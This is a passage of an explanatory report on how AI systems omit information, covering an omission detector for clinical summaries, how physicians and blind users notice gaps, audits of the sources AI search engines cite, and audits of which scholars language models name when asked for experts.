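A language model marked which of the 2.9 million sentences in the patients' records were included in the summaries. A smaller model then learned to predict this for new records. When an AI system summarises a new admission, OmitEHR ranks the sentences in the record by how likely a clinician is to include them. A language model checks whether the summary covers the top 100, and OmitEHR reports any that are missing.

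Two clinicians reviewed the ten highest-ranked candidate omissions for each of 25 AI-written summaries. At least one clinician confirmed 56 percent of the candidates as meaningful omissions, and both confirmed 28 percent. When a language model chose the important sentences instead, the shares were 33 and 7 percent. OmitEHR screened a summary in under 20 seconds for 3 to 13 cents.

These percentages measure precision, so they cannot be compared with the 24.6 percent for the four-step method, which is a kind of recall (the share of faulty notes that the method caught). Lin and colleagues did not measure recall, because the clinicians would have had to read about 580 sentences for every admission.

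A standard based on past summaries also carries over their omissions. If clinicians seldom mentioned a patient's housing, for example, the model would learn that housing does not belong in a summary and would not report its absence. The two clinicians often disagreed, which suggests that no single standard would satisfy everyone.

### Questions with no source to list from

The list-based methods start from a document that contains everything the answer should include. A medical note is based on a transcript or patient record, but the organiser has no document that names every leading physicist in the field. If a chatbot wrote the list, it might well leave out a physicist it had already failed to recall. Requests for literature have the same problem, since no document names every relevant paper.

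An AI search tool could still detect some omissions by listing every physicist named in the pages it retrieved and comparing that list with its answer. This would reveal people left out after retrieval, but not those whose pages the search had missed.

A publication database could supply more names, but not a standard for who counts as a leading expert. Learning one from past decisions, as OmitEHR does, would be risky because a model trained on old conference programmes would learn whom organisers used to invite. It would report a regular speaker's absence more readily than an equally good newcomer's.

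### What physicians and blind users notice

In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (2025), by Biro and colleagues, physicians reviewing AI drafts of replies to patients caught planted omissions about as often as other planted errors. According to epocrates, 13 to 15 of the physicians failed to deal adequately with the errors. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that they missed two thirds of the faulty messages on average. Together, these figures imply that about 20 physicians took part. In a group of that size, the difference between a quarter and a third is one or two people, so the study could have missed a moderate difference in how often physicians caught omissions and other errors.

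Clinicians seem to find more omissions when they have more evidence that something is missing. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians with the source document beside them found about 50 percent of omissions. In another study, radiologists found 62 percent on average, but those omissions were missing words that a reader could detect from the text itself.

People who use AI to describe images often cannot check the description against the image. A blind person who photographs a medicine bottle, for example, cannot see whether the description left out a warning label. *It's trained by non-disabled people* (2025) cites an experiment on misidentification rather than omission, in which blind and low-vision people used a prototype app to identify common foods. They recognised only half of the app's mistakes, even after several attempts.

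An error at least gives the user something to doubt. *SPICA* (2024) tested an AI system that describes videos. One viewer heard a description that included a second person in a scene, but he could hear only one person in the video. He checked the neighbouring frames and concluded that the description was wrong. If the description had left out a silent person instead, he would have had no such reason to check.

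Blind users often compare several outputs. *Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors* (2024) found that they like to combine results from several apps. *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (2025) reports that they also retake photos from other angles or against other backgrounds. It builds on these habits by showing users how several AI descriptions of the same image differ. The *Omission* entry in A11y Paradise's accessibility glossary states that users often recognise an omission only when another description includes the missing detail. The entry does not name the research behind this, but the claim fits what Facebook users experienced when they saw the hidden posts beside their feeds.

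Suppose two apps each independently mention the warning label with probability 0.6. In 48 percent of cases (2 × 0.6 × 0.4), exactly one description mentions the label, and the user discovers that the other left it out. As with repeated questions to a chatbot, comparing the descriptions doesn't help if both apps always omit the same things, and their agreement may give the user false confidence.

### Neglect of missing information

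Psychologists have found that people pay too little attention to what a list leaves out. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might not start, ending with a category for all other problems, and asked how often each would be the cause. Some participants saw a version without several major causes, so they should have given the last category a much larger share. In one version its share should have risen about sixfold, but it only roughly doubled. Experienced mechanics made much the same mistake.

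Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024) tested whether people notice when they are missing information in *The Illusion of Information Adequacy*. They asked 1,261 participants whether two schools should merge. Some read all the arguments, while others read only about half, mostly from one side. Those who read half were about as likely as those who read everything to think they had enough information, and felt just as competent to decide. Their recommendations depended heavily on which half they had read, yet they expected most other people to agree with them.

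These participants were in much the same position as someone reading a fluent AI summary. Nothing in the text indicated that more arguments existed, and they did not suspect it on their own. But the experiment used a made-up case, and people may be more careful with a decision that affects them.

### Why physicians and models seem to differ

In the experiments, models caught false statements much more often than omissions, while physicians caught both at almost the same rate. The physicians caught only a quarter to a third of the omissions, roughly the same share as the list-based methods caught on the test notes. They differed from the models mainly in catching far fewer of the false statements.

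The tasks differed, which explains part of this. The LLM judges could check every statement against a transcript, whereas Fox and colleagues note that the physicians reviewed the drafts without the source document. False statements are much harder to recognise without the source. Experience gave the physicians some help with omissions, since they knew what a reply to a patient normally contains. The results could therefore reflect the materials and knowledge each group had more than a basic difference between human and machine reading. A fair test would give physicians and models the same notes and transcripts, and count false alarms for both.

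Experience alone does not seem to be enough to notice what is missing. The mechanics in the fault-tree experiment knew about causes that the diagram left out but still gave them too little weight, apparently because the diagram shaped what came to mind. In the four-step method, the model that lists the facts never sees the note, so the note cannot influence the list.

The organiser could use this idea even though she cannot list the missing physicists. Before asking the chatbot, she could write down what a good panel should cover, such as the main branches of the subject, several regions of the world and different career stages. She could then check the eight names against each item. If none of them represented a particular branch, region or career stage, she would know to look there for missing physicists, though not who they are.

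## Audits of the sources that AI search uses

If a chatbot gives a conference organiser a list of eight physicists and none of them works in Asia, the organiser can't tell whether the system usually leaves out physicists in Asia or did so only this time. Researchers can find out with an audit, in which they send the system many planned queries from outside and record what it returns. Most audits of AI search record the web pages that a system cites, not the people it names.

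### How an audit works

Auditors choose a sample of queries. They send each one to the AI system and, at about the same time, to an ordinary search engine, and record the links each returns. They also send some queries twice to see how much the citations change by chance.

Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, sent 11,500 queries to Google on 7 and 8 December 2025. For each query they recorded the AI Overview, the first page of ordinary results and the answer from Gemini 2.5 Flash. All three returned sources for 7,439 of the queries. They measured overlap with Jaccard similarity, which is the number of pages on both lists divided by the number on either. For example, two lists of nine pages with three in common have a similarity of

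3 / (9 + 9 − 3) = 0.2.

The average similarity was 0.18 between the overviews and the ordinary results, and 0.11 between the overviews and Gemini's answers, even though Google runs all three systems. Chance explains only part of these differences. When Grossman and colleagues sent 100 queries twice under the same conditions, the two runs had a similarity of 0.78 for ordinary results, 0.66 for overviews and 0.46 for Gemini.

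Low overlap with Google's first page does not prove that an AI system left out anything important, because that page is not a complete list of relevant sources. Results also differ between ordinary search engines. On a similarity measure that gives more weight to top-ranked results, Google's results scored 0.14 against Bing's and 0.23 against Google's own AI overviews.

An audit of citations also misses pages that the system read but did not cite and pages that it never retrieved. An auditor can find some candidates for the second group in the ordinary search results, but has no record of a scholar's page that appears neither there nor among the citations.

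### How often AI Overviews appear

Audits differ widely on how often Google shows an AI Overview, mostly because they use different queries. Xu and colleagues sent 55,393 queries from the United States between 13 March and 21 April 2026 and got an overview for 13.7 percent. Grossman and colleagues got one for 51.5 percent of a sample of real searches. Aral and colleagues, who ran 11,372 queries in 243 countries, report 67 percent for the United States in 2025.

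Xu and colleagues took their queries from Google's list of trending searches. Half of the queries were about sports, and few were questions. Google showed an overview for 64.7 percent of the questions, which is close to the rate Aral and colleagues found with a set of queries that was two-thirds questions. Grossman and colleagues also tried trending searches and got overviews for only 8.1 percent of them.

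The share of queries that produce an AI overview also varies within a single topic. Xu and colleagues got overviews for 7.5 percent of trending political queries, which they considered consistent with Google's stated caution on sensitive subjects. But when Grossman and colleagues asked what particular American politicians were known for, 93.8 percent of the queries produced one.

Whether readers see AI overviews also depends on their country. Aral and colleagues found overviews in 7 countries in 2024 and in 229 a year later, but still none in France, Turkey and China.

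### Which sites AI Overviews cite

The overviews that Xu and colleagues collected cited 61,212 pages, typically eight per overview. The five most common sites were YouTube, Wikipedia, Facebook, Instagram and USA Today, which together received 20 percent of the citations, while 56 percent of the sites appeared only once in 40 days. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) found a similar pattern across several AI search engines, which cited 59 percent of their sites only once.

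On average, 48 percent of the domains in an overview were also among the first ten ordinary links. Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI*, got almost the same result from 4,706 different queries in September 2025. In their study, 53 percent of the domains in overviews were outside Google's top ten, and 27 percent were outside its top hundred, where few readers would have reached them by scrolling. *Navigating the Shift* (2026) also reports low overlap between Google's results and those of four other AI systems for 1,000 requests such as "Top 10 most reliable smartphones".

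How the overviews' sources compare with ordinary results depends on how far down the page the auditor looks. Xu and colleagues, using a credibility score from 0 to 1, found that sources in overviews averaged 0.73, compared with 0.62 for all the links on the first page of results. But the first three ordinary links averaged 0.75, slightly higher than the overviews for the same queries. A reader who seldom looks past the third result therefore doesn't get more credible sources from the overview.

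### Fewer links per answer, more sites overall

Auditors disagree about whether AI search narrows or widens the range of sources, often because they count different things. Suppose ten people each ask a different question about physics. Ordinary search shows all of them the same ten sites, while AI search shows each person four sites that none of the others see. Each person then sees fewer sites with AI search (4 instead of 10), but AI search links to more sites in total (40 instead of 10).

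Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines*, sent 55,936 queries to six AI search engines and to Google and Bing. The AI engines linked to 4.3 pages per answer on average, while Google and Bing linked to 10.3. But 37 percent of all the domains appeared only in AI answers, and 25 percent only in ordinary results. The domain comparison favours the AI engines, because six systems usually find more sites than two.

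Zhang and colleagues also calculated a Gini index for each engine separately. The index is 0 if every site receives the same number of links and approaches 1 if a few sites receive nearly all. It was lower for all six AI engines than for Google or Bing, although the difference was statistically clear for only three. This may be partly because some AI engines cite few sources. An engine that cited only one page in the whole study would score 0. Grok gave no sources in 82 percent of its answers, and Gemini gave none in 38 percent.

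Xu and colleagues found a larger difference. The five most common sites received 20 percent of the links in overviews but 47 percent of the links on first pages of results. They counted about 32 links per results page, and half of these led to platforms such as YouTube, Facebook and Reddit. The difference might have been smaller if they had counted only the ten main results.

Researchers can also measure range by how popular the cited sites are. Grossman and colleagues found that AI systems cite popular sites somewhat less than ordinary search does, and so did Kirsten and colleagues. Aral and colleagues found the opposite, that AI search sends readers to obscure sites less often.

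| Audit | What it measured | AI search | Ordinary search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Pages linked per answer | 4.3 | 10.3 |
| Xu and colleagues | Links to the five most common sites | 20% | 47% |
| Grossman and colleagues | Sources among the 1,000 most popular sites | 36.5% (overviews), 27.9% (Gemini) | 37.8% |
| Kirsten and colleagues | Sources among the 1,000 most popular sites | 34% (overviews) | 38% |
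| Aral and colleagues | Domains outside the million most popular | 23.3% (overviews) | 21.2% |

The last row, which comes from the supplement by Aral and colleagues, shows slightly more obscure domains in overviews and so seems to contradict their conclusion. For their main result, they calculated the share of obscure sites for each query and country and then averaged the shares, so an overview with one link counted as much as one with twenty. Suppose one overview has a single link, to a famous site, and another has nine links, four of them to obscure sites. The average of the two shares is (0 + 44) / 2 = 22 percent, but 4 of the 10 links, or 40 percent, lead to obscure sites. If short overviews mostly cite famous sites, this averaging makes AI search look narrower.

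The queries probably explain less of this disagreement. The Aral and Grossman teams drew on the same collection of real Google questions, and all three teams recorded overviews in the second half of 2025. But Aral's team used a different ranking of popular sites and sent English queries from 243 countries, where ordinary search may return more local sites. The differences for overviews in the last three rows are only 1 to 4 percentage points.

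The difference is larger at the top of the list. Grossman and colleagues found that the first ordinary result came from one of the 1,000 most popular sites for 53 percent of queries, compared with 40 percent for the first source in an overview. Sites outside the top 1,000 therefore appear first more often in overviews than in ordinary results, but this helps them only if people look at the sources.

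Averages across systems also hide large differences between them. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) reports that the most-cited site received 3.1 percent of all citations on the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek and 20 percent on another, Wenxin. *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?* (2026) puts the figure at 28.6 percent for the Doubao app, which relies heavily on Douyin, a video platform also owned by Doubao's parent company, ByteDance. Similarly, Grossman and colleagues found that Google's overviews cite Google's own sites, including YouTube, more often than its ordinary results do.

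### What happens to the content

Different sources can lead to the same facts. Kirsten and colleagues used a language model to identify the main concepts for each query, then counted how many each system mentioned. Google's ordinary results covered 78 percent on average, and the AI systems covered 71 to 78 percent. For Google, however, they counted only concepts in the titles and short extracts on the results page, so a reader who opened the pages would have found more.

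The AI systems did worse on vague or garbled queries, such as "when is a gene". On the queries where the systems agreed least, ordinary search results covered a median of 67 percent of the concepts, compared with 55 percent for AI overviews.

Aral and colleagues report that overviews are less varied than ordinary results on every topic. They measured how much the sentences in an overview differ from each other in meaning, and did the same for the extracts on a results page. Sentences from one text would probably resemble each other more than extracts from ten separate pages, even if both covered the same concepts, so the two audits can both be right.

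AI search may omit disagreement between sources more readily than it omits facts. Kirsten and colleagues asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether it is rare for K-pop songs to have titles entirely in Korean. The AI systems gave a plain yes or no 74 percent of the time. With ordinary search, the top ten results all pointed the same way for only 16 percent of the questions. People who read only the AI answer therefore usually could not see the disagreement that the results page usually showed. When Kirsten and colleagues repeated the questions five minutes later, the systems changed their verdict on 9 to 27 percent of them.

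### Well-known brands

These audits compare websites, but an obscure website can recommend only famous brands. Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026), in *The Popular Get More Popular*, studied the brands. They put 80 Italian shopping questions, such as which car insurance to choose, to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Perplexity's Sonar. They asked each question ten times, with and without web search and with and without a short description of the buyer, and collected 19,200 answers. They measured a brand's popularity by how often people in Italy search for it on Google.

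The most popular fifth of brands appeared 1.4 to 2.8 times as often as the average brand, both in the text and among the cited sites. Web search made almost no difference to the advantage of popular brands. A brand with ten times as many Google searches as another appeared in 0.87 more answers per hundred without web search and 0.89 more with it. One reason may be that the model searches for names it learned in training, as Chen and Koudas also found. For the travel questions, GPT-5.5 included 45 percent of the most popular brands it mentioned in its first search, but only 7 percent of the least popular ones.

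Popular brands may also deserve more mentions because they are better. To test this, Monaco and colleagues gave four models five product pages to rank and changed only the names on one page. The page ranked 0.44 places lower under an invented brand and product name than under its real ones. But when they put the names of other real brands on the page, more famous brands did not rank significantly higher than less famous ones. When the facts are on the page, whether the model recognises a brand seems to matter more than how famous the brand is.

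Making the prompt more specific, by describing a buyer who wanted to spend as little as possible, reduced the effect of brand popularity by about a fifth. If the same is true of people, the organiser might get the names of some less famous physicists by describing her conference in detail.

The audit covers 1,176 brands, each of which at least one system mentioned five times or more. Its figures therefore exclude companies that the systems never name. Monaco and colleagues also did not run the same questions through ordinary search, so they cannot say whether AI search favours popular brands more than Google's results do.

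### Pages retrieved but not cited

Researchers need a log of a system's searches to find out which pages it visited but did not cite. Strauss and colleagues had such logs for the spring 2025 answers they studied, and calculated an "attribution gap", the number of pages a system visited minus the number it cited. The median gap was five pages for Perplexity's models, four for Google's and zero for OpenAI's.

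The zero gap is misleading. About 7 percent of the pages that OpenAI's models cited were not in the log, so either the log was incomplete or the models cited those pages from memory. Strauss and colleagues suspect that OpenAI removed most of the uncited pages from the log before releasing it. If so, a company can close its attribution gap without crediting any more sources. They recommend a standard record of every search, from the query to the final citation, so that outsiders can compare companies fairly.

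Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*, observed retrieval more directly by reading the data that ChatGPT's website sends to the browser while it answers. This data lists the pages that the system retrieved as well as those it cited. Between late March and late July 2026, they asked GPT-5.5 Instant 80 questions 20 times each. On average, it retrieved 23 main results per answer and cited 6.5 pages. The 6.5 includes supporting pages that readers may not see listed separately, so ChatGPT cited at most 28 percent of the main results.

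A model can search more without citing many more pages. On a smaller set of questions, GPT-5.4 Thinking ran 12 searches per answer and retrieved 74 pages, but cited only 8.

The retrieved pages also changed from run to run. Over 20 runs, GPT-5.5 Instant retrieved an average of 132 different pages per question. Of these pages, 45 percent appeared in only one run, and only 8 percent appeared in at least 14.

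The logs may also help explain why the system never retrieves some pages. Half of the questions were in Chinese, and GPT-5.5 Instant searched only in English in 70 percent of the runs on those questions. Pages in Chinese had little chance of being retrieved in those runs, however well they answered the question. To someone auditing only the citations, this would look like a shortage of good Chinese sources.

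Jiang and colleagues also tested the common practice of auditing through an API, a connection for software developers, instead of the website that ordinary users see. OpenAI's API and Google Search together returned only 26 percent of the pages and 49 percent of the sites that ChatGPT's website cited. Audits through an API, including the one by Chen and Koudas, may therefore describe how a system works without showing which pages its users get.

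### Reddit's two sudden falls

The sources that AI search uses change often. Kirsten and colleagues repeated their queries after about two months and found that the pages in Google's overviews overlapped only 18 percent with the earlier ones, compared with 45 percent for ordinary results. The changes usually affect many sites a little, but in August 2026 one of the largest sources almost disappeared from ChatGPT within a week.

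From 18 July to 7 August, the discussion forum site Reddit received a steady 3.83 percent of the citations in ChatGPT's search answers, among the largest shares of any site. Its share began to fall on 8 August, dropped below 1 percent on 14 August, and averaged 0.52 percent over the four days to 17 August, a drop of 86 percent. OpenAI announced nothing, but ChatGPT had changed how it turns questions into search queries on 8 August. The timing suggests that this change caused the drop but does not prove it.

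*Invisible Source Skew* (Klonick and DiResta, 2026) reports these figures from Promptwatch, a commercial firm that tracks citations in AI answers and helps clients appear in them. The firm benefits when companies worry about their visibility. Its figures also depend on which questions it tracks, and different questions might show a smaller or larger fall.

Growth in citations to other sites is unlikely to be the main cause of the fall in Reddit's share. If the number of citations to Reddit had stayed the same, the total would have had to grow more than sevenfold (3.83 / 0.52 = 7.4) to lower its share this much.

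Reddit's share of ChatGPT citations had similarly fallen in September 2025, from about 10 percent to about 2 percent. Around 11 September, Google had stopped letting automated tools request 100 results at once, which limited them to the top 10 or 20. If ChatGPT depended on such tools, it would have lost access to Reddit threads that ranked lower. But Semrush, a company that sells search data, thought this change was too small to explain the whole fall and suggested that OpenAI might also have deliberately reduced its reliance on a few heavily cited sources. Reddit's share price fell by more than 10 percent as investors tried to work out what had happened.

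Other sites have reported similar losses. Crowe (2026), in *ChatGPT citation drops look like unannounced Google core updates*, writes that ChatGPT's citations to major publishers fell by up to 90 percent while the publishers' Google rankings stayed stable. The 90 percent figure is only the worst case. The stable rankings suggest that the publishers' pages had not suddenly become worse.

These episodes make it harder to learn from experience what a system covers. Someone who found in July that ChatGPT reliably included Reddit complaints about a dishwasher might take the absence of complaints in late August as a good sign about the machine. By then their absence was weaker evidence, but she could not have learned that from the answer.

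### The argument about invisible source skew

Klonick and DiResta use the Reddit case to argue more broadly that ordinary product decisions at AI companies gradually change what the public learns, an effect they call "invisible source skew." They argue that what a system retrieves, what its sources keep up to date and what a company can buy for training deserve as much attention as the bad material that somebody adds, such as propaganda or machine-written junk, which is the focus of most discussion of AI and misinformation. Each decision may be sensible and intend no harm, but people outside the companies cannot see or challenge the combined effect.

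Their second example is Grokipedia, an AI-written encyclopedia from Elon Musk's company xAI. It had apparently not updated an article since 24 April 2026, and more than 13,000 suggested corrections were waiting for a decision. Other AI systems kept citing it, an estimated 356,000 times in all. Someone who reads an answer based on Grokipedia may not learn that it was the source, or that its updates had stopped.

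The third example concerns training data. In August 2026, Google won a bankruptcy auction for Spirit Airlines' internal records, including about 100 million emails, with a $10 million bid. The sale was not yet final when Klonick and DiResta wrote. A healthy company is unlikely to sell its emails, so models may learn how businesses work mostly from businesses that failed.

Klonick and DiResta accept that newspapers, libraries and encyclopedias also chose what to include, but argue that readers could at least see which institution had made the choice.

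The Reddit example supports the argument best, because the change was measured and readers had no sign of it. But fewer citations do not prove that Reddit lost influence, since a model trained on Reddit can repeat what its users say without visiting the site. The figures also do not show that the answers got worse, because ChatGPT may have replaced forum posts with better sources. The Grokipedia case is partly a problem of false statements, as an outdated article can be wrong as well as incomplete. The Spirit case is the most speculative, and Klonick and DiResta acknowledge that nobody knows how Google would use the data.

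The word "invisible" also needs qualifying, because a company that pays for tracking can notice such a change quickly. Promptwatch published its figures within days of the fall. Ordinary readers are less able to notice it, because each of them sees only a few answers and has no earlier ones to compare them with.

### Blocking, paywalls and licences

Some sites are missing because their owners chose to keep AI companies out. Owners can state in a site's robots.txt file what crawlers may use. By adding an instruction about "Google-Extended", they can ask Google not to train Gemini on their pages or use the pages as sources for its answers. This does not affect the pages' place in ordinary search.

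Blocking Google-Extended has a clear effect on Gemini. Grossman and colleagues found 21 large publishers, including the New York Times, the BBC, Reuters and Nature, that Gemini never cited, although Google's ordinary results and its overviews each used every one of them for at least 20 queries. All 21 had blocked Google-Extended.

The effect on AI Overviews is harder to explain. Google says the instruction does not apply to them, and they sometimes cite sites that use it. Yet these sites were less likely to appear in overviews than in ordinary results, even after Grossman and colleagues adjusted for popularity and subject. The instruction may not be the cause, because sites that block AI may differ from others in some way that the analysis did not account for.

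Blocking AI crawlers is common among news publishers, many of whom fear that AI answers will reduce their traffic and revenue. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) found that about 75 percent of the publishers in its sample had blocked an OpenAI crawler at some point. Fewer than 10 percent of the largest retailers blocked AI crawlers.

Unreliable sites seldom block AI crawlers. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) compared the robots.txt files of reputable news sites and misinformation sites. Among sites that had such a file, 61 percent of the reputable ones mentioned at least one AI crawler in it, compared with 12 percent of the misinformation sites. If AI systems obey these files, they have fewer good sources to choose from.

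The measured effect on answers seems modest so far. For questions about American politicians, 15 percent of Gemini's sources had a medium or low credibility rating, compared with 11.4 percent for overviews and 10.6 percent for ordinary results. Only about half of the sources had a rating, and Gemini may differ from Google Search for reasons other than blocking.

The effects of paywalls and licences are much less clear. None of these audits compared similar pages with and without a paywall. Reddit had licensing deals with OpenAI and Google, reportedly worth 60 to 70 million dollars each, but its share of ChatGPT's citations still fell twice. A licence therefore does not guarantee citations, though it may still have an effect, because Reddit might have had even fewer citations without one. A fair test would compare publishers' citations before and after they signed a licence.

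Site owners who want more citations often follow advice to add question-and-answer blocks or summary boxes to their pages. Chen and Koudas found that question-and-answer blocks gave no advantage when they compared pages of the same website. Across websites, pages with a block received 18 percent more citations than pages without one, but the better-cited websites also used such blocks more often. A close match between the page's text and the questions people ask did help. Rewriting alone seems to do little. Monaco and colleagues rewrote their product pages in three recommended styles without changing any facts, and the pages rose by an average of 0.02 places out of five.

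## Audits of the scholars and papers that AI models name

Audits of citations can show which websites an AI search tool prefers. To learn which experts a chatbot leaves out, such as physicists, researchers ask it for names many times and compare its answers with records of who works in the field. Lisette Espín-Noboa of the Complexity Science Hub in Vienna has co-written three such audits, all titled *Whose Name Comes Up?*.

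### Physicists from six open models

Barolo, Valentin and colleagues (2025), in *Whose Name Comes Up?*, asked six open-weight models, without web search, to name physicists. Some requests were for the top 5 or top 100 experts in physics, and some were for experts in a large field (condensed matter and materials, with about 86,000 authors) or a small one (physics education research, with about 1,000). Other requests specified a decade, a career stage or a "twin", meaning a physicist with a record similar to a given person's. The researchers checked the names against the publication records of the American Physical Society (APS).

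Most of the names were real. For most models, more than 80 percent of the names belonged to an APS author when the request was for top experts, a field or a decade. The share was lower for requests about career stages and twins. The models were worse at meeting the other conditions in a request. Fewer than 75 percent of the physicists they named for a decade had been active in it, and even the best model got the career stage right only slightly more than half the time. Nearly all the models did better with senior physicists than with early-career ones. An organiser who asked for early-career speakers and confirmed that every name was real could still end up with a list of senior physicists.

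The physicists on a list often worked in the same countries, especially when a smaller model wrote it. Barolo and colleagues suggest that this may reflect the APS records, where the United States dominates. Names that software classified as Asian appeared less often than in the APS records, and names it classified as White appeared more often, although Asian names are the largest group in the records. The overall shares of men and women were close to those in the records, but when asked for the top five experts, four of the six models named only men.

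The models also favoured physicists with many publications, many citations and long careers. When asked for top experts, they mostly named people who ranked above the 78th percentile of APS authors on every measure. Top experts should rank high, so the preference matters more when the user did not ask for fame, as with the requests for early-career physicists. One model, Gemma 2, included Nobel laureates in about half of its recommendations.

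AI models sometimes seem to choose scholars by how their names sound. When Barolo and colleagues asked for physicists similar to a randomly chosen man with a Spanish name, all the Llama models returned Latino names.

### How the second audit scored a list

Espín-Noboa and Méndez (2026), in *Whose Name Comes Up?*, tested 22 models on the same kinds of request. They repeated each prompt twice a day for 31 days, or for ten days with Google's Gemini models. They measured refusals (the share of attempts in which a model declined to answer) and validity (the share of requests that produced a usable list within three attempts). Validity ranged from 0.43 to 1.00. They also scored the lists on seven other measures.

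| Measure | What it captures | Range of model averages |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicates | Share of a list that repeats an earlier name | 0.00–0.12 |
| Consistency | Jaccard similarity between one list and the next from the same prompt | 0.14–0.61 |
| Factuality | Share of the different names that match an APS author | 0.63–0.93 |
| Connectedness | How far the matched authors form one network of coauthors instead of separate groups | 0.03–0.26 |
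| Similarity | How alike their publication, citation and career figures are | 0.43–0.60 |
| Gender diversity | How evenly they divide among the gender categories | 0.44–0.69 |
| Gender parity | How closely their gender shares match those of all APS authors | 0.54–0.70 |

The last two are easy to confuse. Let p be the share of a list in a given category, q that category's share of all APS authors, and n the number of categories. Then

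diversity = −Σ p log p / log n

parity = 1 − ½ Σ |p − q|

where each sum runs over all the categories. Suppose, to simplify, that there are only two categories and that 80 percent of physicists are men.

| List of ten | Diversity | Parity |
|---|---|---|
| 10 men | 0 | 0.8 |
| 8 men, 2 women | 0.72 | 1 |
| 5 men, 5 women | 1 | 0.7 |

The list with no women gets a higher parity score than the balanced one because it is closer to the make-up of the field. The score also doesn't show which group is missing.

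Espín-Noboa and Méndez also calculated parity for prominence, after sorting APS authors into four strata by citations or publications. The top stratum holds the top 5 percent, and the others hold roughly 15, 30 and 50 percent. A correct list of the five greatest living physicists would come entirely from the top stratum and have a parity of only 0.05. Every prompt in the audit asked for "leading scientists", so the low parity for prominence (0.31 to 0.44 for citations) is partly a result of the models following the prompts.

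The factuality measure can also misclassify names. A name counts as real if it resembles that of any APS author, so an invented physicist with a common name can pass. The measure also counts a real physicist as invented if they never published with the APS.

DeepSeek's chat model had the highest factuality, at 0.93. All the models did worse when the physicists also had to match a requested field or career stage. Between 37 and 65 percent of names matched the field, and 42 to 81 percent matched the career stage. The models did better when asked for physicists from a particular decade, with 67 to 84 percent of names matching. Models that reason before answering named more real physicists but produced a usable list less often.

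The lists changed a good deal within hours. The 22 models had an average consistency of about 0.31, and two eight-name lists that share four names would score 0.33 (4 / 12). A physicist's absence from one list is therefore weak evidence that they will be absent from even the same model's next list.

### What users can change

A user or developer can try to get a better list by changing the settings, the prompt or the sources. Espín-Noboa and Méndez tested one method of each kind.

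The researchers first raised the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance affects the model's choice of words. The names then varied more between lists, but diversity and parity hardly changed. More randomness apparently brought in different people of much the same kind, which limits what the organiser can gain by asking the same question again.

Next they asked for lists of 100 that were diverse or contained only certain groups. Asking for a balance of men and women raised gender diversity, but more of the names failed to match a real physicist. Factuality fell furthest when they asked only for women, while asking only for men had little effect. The models may have known fewer female physicists by name and made up the rest, though the audit did not test this. (Gender parity also fell when they asked only for women, but a list without men can hardly match a field that is mostly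 male.)

Espín-Noboa and Méndez tested the third method, web search, only on Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They conclude that it mainly improves technical quality, but their detailed results are less favourable. With web search, both models produced fewer usable lists on almost every task, and their lists were usually less consistent. Factuality was already high and barely changed. The clearest improvement was that Gemini 2.5 Pro refused more of the nonsensical requests, such as requests for physicists similar to a fictional character.

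With web search, the listed physicists were less diverse in gender and ethnicity, and those on each list became slightly more alike. Parity stayed mostly stable but fell for lists of 100. Espín-Noboa and Méndez suggest that the web favours senior scholars and those in developed countries, who tend to be more visible online. As with the brands that Monaco and colleagues studied, web search alone does not seem to help a chatbot find overlooked scholars.

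No single method improved both factuality and parity. Combining web search with a request for diversity gave more diverse lists than web search alone, but less diverse ones than the request alone, and more of the names were wrong.

### Who asks, and how many names they want

Sánchez-Guzmán, Eberhard and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Name Comes Up?*, extended the audits to 43 models and six disciplines, from biology to sociology. They wrote 2,160 prompts and sent each one to every model ten times, for a total of 928,800 queries. Each prompt gave the user a role and a country, such as a doctoral student in Ecuador looking for an advisor. The prompts were in English, Spanish or German and asked for one, five or ten junior or senior professors. The team compared the names the models gave with records of 6.7 million scholars.

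The choice of model explained 41 percent of the variation in whether the answer was usable, but very little of the variation in who appeared on the list. The user's country, given in the prompt, had a much larger effect on the list, explaining 31 percent of the variation in how many different countries the scholars came from and 24 percent of the variation in their ethnic diversity. The language and role in the prompt had almost no effect.

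The language result covers only three European languages, and the ethnicity classifications are rough. When two people judged the ethnicity of 100 scholars from their names alone, they agreed on only 64.

Prompts from Japan produced the least varied lists, and the scholars on them were the most cited. Sánchez-Guzmán and colleagues suggest that this may be partly an error in the records, because databases often merge researchers whose Asian names look the same in the Latin alphabet, which would give one entry the citations of several people.

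They also scored whether each scholar worked in the user's country. The share who did was 0.18 higher for prompts from Japan than for prompts from Germany, and about 0.3 lower for prompts from Ecuador. The prompts never asked for local scholars, so a professor in Brazil could be a useful answer for a student in Ecuador who wants to study topology, even though it is scored as a mistake. The difference shows that models respond to the user's country, but not that the answers for Ecuador are worse.

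Asking for ten professors instead of one lowered the share who worked in the right discipline by 42 percentage points. Some of this drop may come from the records used to check disciplines. In a check of 38 recommendations, the automatic test confirmed only half of the scholars whose discipline was right, and it may miss more of the obscure scholars who appear on longer lists.

Longer lists also had higher parity, but this is mostly arithmetic. In a field where 80 percent are men, draw one name at random. It has an 80 percent chance of being a man's, which gives a parity of 0.8, and a 20 percent chance of being a woman's, which gives 0.2. The average is

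0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

For ten names drawn at random, average parity is about 0.90, which is 0.22 higher than for the shorter list, even though both draws are equally fair. Sánchez-Guzmán and colleagues found that gender parity rose by about 0.20 between lists of one and lists of ten, and they too attribute the rise to list length. Auditors who compare parity between two chatbots therefore have to ask both for the same number of names.

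The newest models in these three audits date from 2025. Current models may name more real people or follow the conditions more closely, but the audits give little reason to expect their lists to be more representative. In the third audit, larger models and reasoning models were more accurate but not clearly more representative.

### What models remember about individuals

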